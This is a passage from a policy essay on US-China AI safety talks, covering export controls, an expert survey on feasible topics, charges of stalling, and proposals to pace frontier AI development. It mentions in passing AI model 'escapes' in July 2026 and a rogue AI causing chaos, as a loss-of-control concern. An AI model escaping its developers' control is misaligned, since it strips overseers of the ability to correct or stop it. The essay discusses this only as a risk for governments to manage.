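The second step fits the evidence that Chinese institutions tend to rank loss of control as a distant problem. McGuire adds that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) offers a different guess about what Beijing fears. The Communist Party cares above all about staying in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China would threaten that. The Party thinks its own labs are under control, so it may worry most about an American lab that rushes out a model under commercial pressure. This is speculation, but plausible after the escapes of July 2026. If it is right, Beijing already has a reason to want limits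 on American AI, even if the American lead doesn't grow.

McGuire draws on Chinese views of arms control for the third step. Leading military strategists in China have called it a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet decline. Beall heard something similar in Beijing. When he mentioned that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire also thinks it matters that China's leaders never went through such a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement and a partial test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

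McGuire thought the pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons was probably "a class of one", because he saw no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. Six months later, Bessent announced an agreement that humans would be involved in all major military operations. If Bessent's account is accurate, McGuire was too pessimistic. But the Chinese account is vague, and "major" is open to interpretation. A pledge like this also does nothing to slow China's progress in AI. MacCarthy and Schonander say the governments negotiated only when and how to announce the nuclear pledge, since each already thought the policy was a good idea. The military pledge may be similar, in which case it isn't much evidence about whether the two countries would agree to limits that put them at a disadvantage.

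The fourth step overstates the difficulty of verification, because satellites and inspectors could check at least the largest data centres. It is also hard to reconcile with the fifth, in which McGuire expects a China that is far behind to keep its word for fear that Washington's superior models would catch it cheating. If better models can detect violations, verification isn't impossible, and it would be worth knowing how much today's models could detect.

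The fifth step is the most doubtful. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the talks at GovAI, points out that China appears to be racing for parity in nuclear weapons "rather than negotiate controls from 'behind'". This is about the closest precedent there is, and it suggests that a weaker China builds up before it negotiates. McGuire's own evidence supports this conclusion. If Chinese strategists believe that strong countries use arms control to protect their lead, a longer American lead should make them more suspicious of arms control.

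According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers already think the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. McGuire's plan depends on Washington staying willing to bargain even when it no longer needs to. A future administration might well prove the observers right, since a country two years ahead has much less reason to accept limits on itself.

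It is also uncertain how far export controls can extend the American lead. McGuire thinks much tighter controls could extend it from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and says Chinese developers make up some of the gap by buying, renting and smuggling American chips. Geopolitechs instead cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who says Chinese firms adapted to the controls through better software and workarounds. Tighter controls can stop some of the workarounds but can't undo the software improvements.

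Anthropic has made a stronger case for keeping a lead, one that doesn't depend on Beijing agreeing to anything. As the news site Domino Theory summarises it, if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less, and both governments may delay safety rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic sells AI models and gains from weaker Chinese competition, so its motives are mixed.

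### What the defenders share with him

A defender of talks could accept most of McGuire's list. McGuire grants that the two countries have a real common interest, and that a dialogue could build relationships and prepare for serious negotiations. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that even tighter export controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

Beall's position is closer still. He went to China as a sceptic of broad cooperation and came back wanting what he calls a "competition floor". The United States would tighten export controls and compete as hard as it could, but it would coordinate with China on the few dangers that cross borders, which for Beall are the use of AI as a weapon and runaway AI. Beall and McGuire both want American leverage, but Beall thought in May 2026 that Trump already had enough to seek a deal on those dangers, while McGuire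 thought Washington had to build more first. But Beall was asking for much less. He wanted one sentence in a joint statement, and an official on each side with the authority to work out the rest.

Critics usually target "chips for safety", a bargain in which the US would loosen export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, but most of the policy researchers who defend talks also reject the idea. Sebastian Mallaby, who is also at the Council on Foreign Relations, supports it. In an interview that Domino Theory quotes, he called export controls "an act of aggression" and argued that they had failed to stop China from building powerful AI, so Washington should be willing to trade them for a safety pact. Singer, by contrast, says Washington should refuse any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024, and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. MacCarthy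 and Schonander rule out giving China better chips in return for restrictions on its open models.

They are right to refuse, mainly because Washington can't get chips back once American companies have shipped them, while a Chinese lab can stop running safety tests whenever it likes. The United States also has no reliable way to check most of what China would promise.

Renting out computing power would be easier to reverse. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Ranch, suggests stopping all chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with some monitoring for dangerous uses. Washington could then cut off a customer that broke the rules. The essay doesn't propose this in exchange for safety commitments, and admits Beijing would probably find the arrangement condescending. The US has since restricted such access instead. Under a rule of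 16 November 2026, data centres anywhere in the world need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

Offering China the chips now available may not win much in return either. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry, AsiaOne reported. More advanced chips would presumably appeal to China more, but they would also be more dangerous to sell.

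Matt Sheehan's "safety in parallel" approach doesn't involve trading concessions, so American delegates who follow it can leave, having wasted only the trip, if the Chinese side has come just to bargain over chips.

### Whether one side can keep chips off the table

The United States can decide on its own not to relax chip controls in exchange for promises, but Chinese delegates could still spend the meeting on the controls, or Beijing could stay away until it gets concessions.

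Many people in Beijing don't accept that chips and safety are separate subjects. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in Track II talks, reports that many Chinese policy analysts ask how they can trust an American safety proposal while Washington treats AI as a zero-sum contest and keeps tightening controls on hardware. They worry that the proposal might be another way to hold China back. Some also fear that joint testing of models could be used to spy on Chinese companies. Others doubt that an American promise would survive the next Congress or election.

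Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks Americans make this worse when they describe export controls as a form of AI safety. The Silicon Ranch essay replies to Qian that controls do reduce catastrophic risk by limiting how many people have access to powerful AI. But it concedes that controls create winners and losers, and that Americans shouldn't expect Chinese researchers to support the controls. It also argues that engagement can survive the controls because different institutions handle each. That is a fair point about scientists and think tanks, but it doesn't apply to government talks, where the same administration restricts the chips and sends the delegation.

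Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group thinks the way Washington talks about China matters too. In a reply to Anthropic quoted by Domino Theory, he warned that publicly attributing China's progress to theft and loopholes would make technical dialogue "harder, not easier".

Beall's trip was more encouraging. Everyone he met in China complained about export controls, limits on renting computing power and the US trade blacklist, in that order. Then they asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. Perhaps the complaints are a formality that Chinese delegates have to complete before they can discuss anything else. If so, an American delegation could listen politely to them and then move on to managing risk.

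The November rule was a harder test, because it came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Its title refers to "American super intelligence technology", a term the administration also uses for the subject of the safety dialogue. The rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, to stop the chips from reaching China. China's foreign ministry said the rule went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. But Xi didn't cancel the meeting. He met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, according to Ng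 (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

This is good evidence that new chip controls don't automatically end talks between presidents, but weaker evidence that the official dialogue will continue. China had promised another round in November, and neither government appears to have announced one. The chip rule is an obvious possible reason, but the presidents may have covered the subject themselves, or the officials may have run late, as they did after the May summit.

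The way the governments have organised the talks makes chips harder to exclude. Kimmel suggests that the two sides already discuss export controls in economic channels and should keep them there. But the AI talks began in an economic channel too, and Bessent leads the American side on both subjects. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so a quarrel over tariffs could easily disrupt the AI talks.

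The agreed subject is also broad. The two governments will exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and a Chinese official could reasonably call access to chips a benefit. EconoTimes noted that the Chinese summary doesn't mention the narrower topics Bessent expects to discuss.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that if China may not use the talks to loosen chip controls, the United States should not use them to weaken Chinese AI, for instance by pressing Chinese labs to give up open models. This is a fair deal between rivals, but Bessent says the talks are meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and a model that anyone can download is the easiest kind for a terrorist to get. Delegates could still discuss how to make open models more secure, which MacCarthy and Schonander support, though they say securing them is an unsolved technical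 problem.

### What thirteen people think is feasible

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in Track II talks or AI safety which topics the governments could usefully discuss. The former officials had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden. Both groups scored twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, and on value, meaning how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

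Both groups thought cooperation on these issues would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached an agreement, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

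Four topics did best on feasibility and value combined:

- the danger that current or near-future models could help people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Of these, only nuclear risk passed the former officials' 50 percent mark. The other three did well because people thought they were important or because the Track II group was more hopeful.

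A survey this small can't measure expert opinion. With only seven former officials, one of them rating a topic 4 instead of 2 would have raised the group's average by about 0.29 points. Kimmel recruited the officials from his own professional contacts, and the Track II group from contacts and referrals, so people who think like him may be overrepresented. The officials' answers reflect only American experience. The two groups may also have defined meaningful progress differently. For example, a former negotiator might count only a signed agreement, while a researcher might count a good discussion of testing.

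Still, as critics would predict, people who have negotiated with Beijing for the US government expect less from it than people who meet Chinese scientists do. Experience may have made the officials more realistic. It could also be that they mostly remember talks about cybersecurity and trade, where the two countries' interests clash more than they do over bioterrorism.

Loss of control worries many of the scientists most, but it is not among the four leading topics. The same preference for discussing misuse appears elsewhere. McGuire's example of a shared interest is a non-state actor with a biological weapon, and a commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's security centre, calls misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. Governments can agree that terrorists are dangerous without restraining their own labs. If officials start with the easiest subjects,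 the talks could go well for years and barely address loss of control, the danger that led the scientists to ask for them.

### Stalling, and looking responsible

Kimmel also sets out the hawks' case that Beijing is often happy with things as they are and that long talks put off any change. Chinese officials may also want an extra item for a summit communiqué, or a reputation as a "responsible power". Kimmel calls these points fair and replies that cooperation on some topics would still protect both countries. That is true, but it doesn't answer the hawks' charge of stalling, because China could use talks on even a worthwhile topic to stall.

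Stalling does harm only if Washington delays something during the talks. As far as the public knows, it delayed very little in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, as Lim and Kok reported, and Bessent met He Lifeng twelve days later. The November chip rule came out just before a summit. The administration considered acting against Chinese open models and held back, but the Center for American Progress attributes that to objections from American technology companies. Officials may have quietly shelved other measures, so the record isn't conclusive. Future administrations might also be more tempted to delay a new control to keep a summit pleasant.

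A related charge is that Beijing uses talks to delay binding rules on AI, but at the moment it has no need to, because Washington doesn't want such rules either. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules, while Xi asked for coordination.

The same contrast complicates the charge about prestige. Xi did gain from the year's diplomacy. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports analysts' view that Trump got little out of three summits while Xi strengthened his position in the world. But that gain came from the summits as a whole, with their airport greetings and state visits, and a working meeting between a few testing experts would add very little to it. China can also look responsible just by offering to discuss AI safety when the United States refuses.

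Talks with Washington may even reduce Beijing's prestige. China presents itself as a voice for developing countries and says the UN should govern AI. Geopolitechs reports that some analysts worry a two-power arrangement with the United States would undercut that position. This may be one reason for Chinese officials to prefer talks that seem important but lead to few decisions.

The critics have a stronger case about publicity. Beall wanted the two presidents to acknowledge shared AI risk in a joint statement, and Kimmel wanted them to affirm that catastrophic risks require bilateral talks. Lower officials can treat such statements as permission to do practical work, which matters a good deal in the Chinese system. But Xi also gets the credit before anyone has done the work. The September announcement had this problem because Beijing could immediately cite an incident channel that existed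 only on paper.

### Agreeing on the pace of development

Some defenders think information and good practice won't be enough. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies warned in an open letter that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify how pacing would work. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

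The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, turned the idea into a proposed agenda for the September talks. It wanted the American side to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese. The Americans would then ask outright whether China was open to slowing development when a genuine security threat required it. It also proposed five outcomes for the talks, and the governments have so far partly achieved some of them.

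| Proposal | What the governments had announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | An agreement to set up an incident channel |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would call for slower development | Nothing |
| A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, but no group on pacing |
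| A joint declaration that both sides should publish research on keeping AI under control | Nothing |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | Separate texts on the dialogue in September, and a pledge on military decisions in November by Bessent's account |

Even this agenda contains no binding limit. A red phone and a working group are ways to exchange information, and publishing research is a practice. Only defining a threat is a step towards a limit, which would come later. So the modest and the ambitious defenders differ less over the next meeting than over what they hope for by 2030.

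The think tank argues that better methods of alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers intend, give nobody a lasting competitive advantage. It thinks the United States might gain from publishing them even if China published nothing, because Chinese labs could then build safer models. But training on human feedback is an alignment method, so publishing some of the most effective methods would probably also help a rival to compete.

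Other proposals, such as MIRI's treaty to stop superintelligence, go much further. Kimmel cites a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China declare their computing power to each other and agree to pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel calls it wide-eyed, because Beijing may see such a deal as containment in disguise and is reluctant to accept the openness that arms control needs. According to Geopolitechs, American experts have also suggested that both countries build a kill switch into their frontier systems.

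McGuire's objections are most convincing against plans like these, which would ask China to stop while it was behind. An agreement to slow down could suit Beijing better if it slowed the United States more, but then Washington would have little reason to sign. Both countries might still accept one if they came to fear the technology more than each other. In September, Bessent blamed the lack of a pause on China's unwillingness, which leaves that possibility slightly open. The Center for American Progress notes that one could read his remark optimistically, as a hint that Chinese cooperation would change the American position. Trump's speech in Shenzhen makes that reading less likely for now.

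American safety rules could give Washington a competitive reason to want matching rules in China, whatever it thinks about loss of control. Geopolitechs points out that if the government makes American labs wait for a review before they release their strongest models, Chinese labs will catch up faster unless they have to wait too.

Any agreement on pace would still need to define a "genuine security threat". The Center for American Progress took the phrase from a late-summer post by China's state broadcaster, which set out two principles for talks with the United States. The first was to separate genuine security threats from "what is merely technological competition". The second was that Washington should show its rules bind American companies before it asks China to restrict anything. The think tank believes the United States has mostly met the second, because it has already delayed some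 American models and state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI. The first will be much harder to agree on, because Washington says advanced chips in Chinese hands threaten its security, while Beijing says the United States is withholding them to win the competition.
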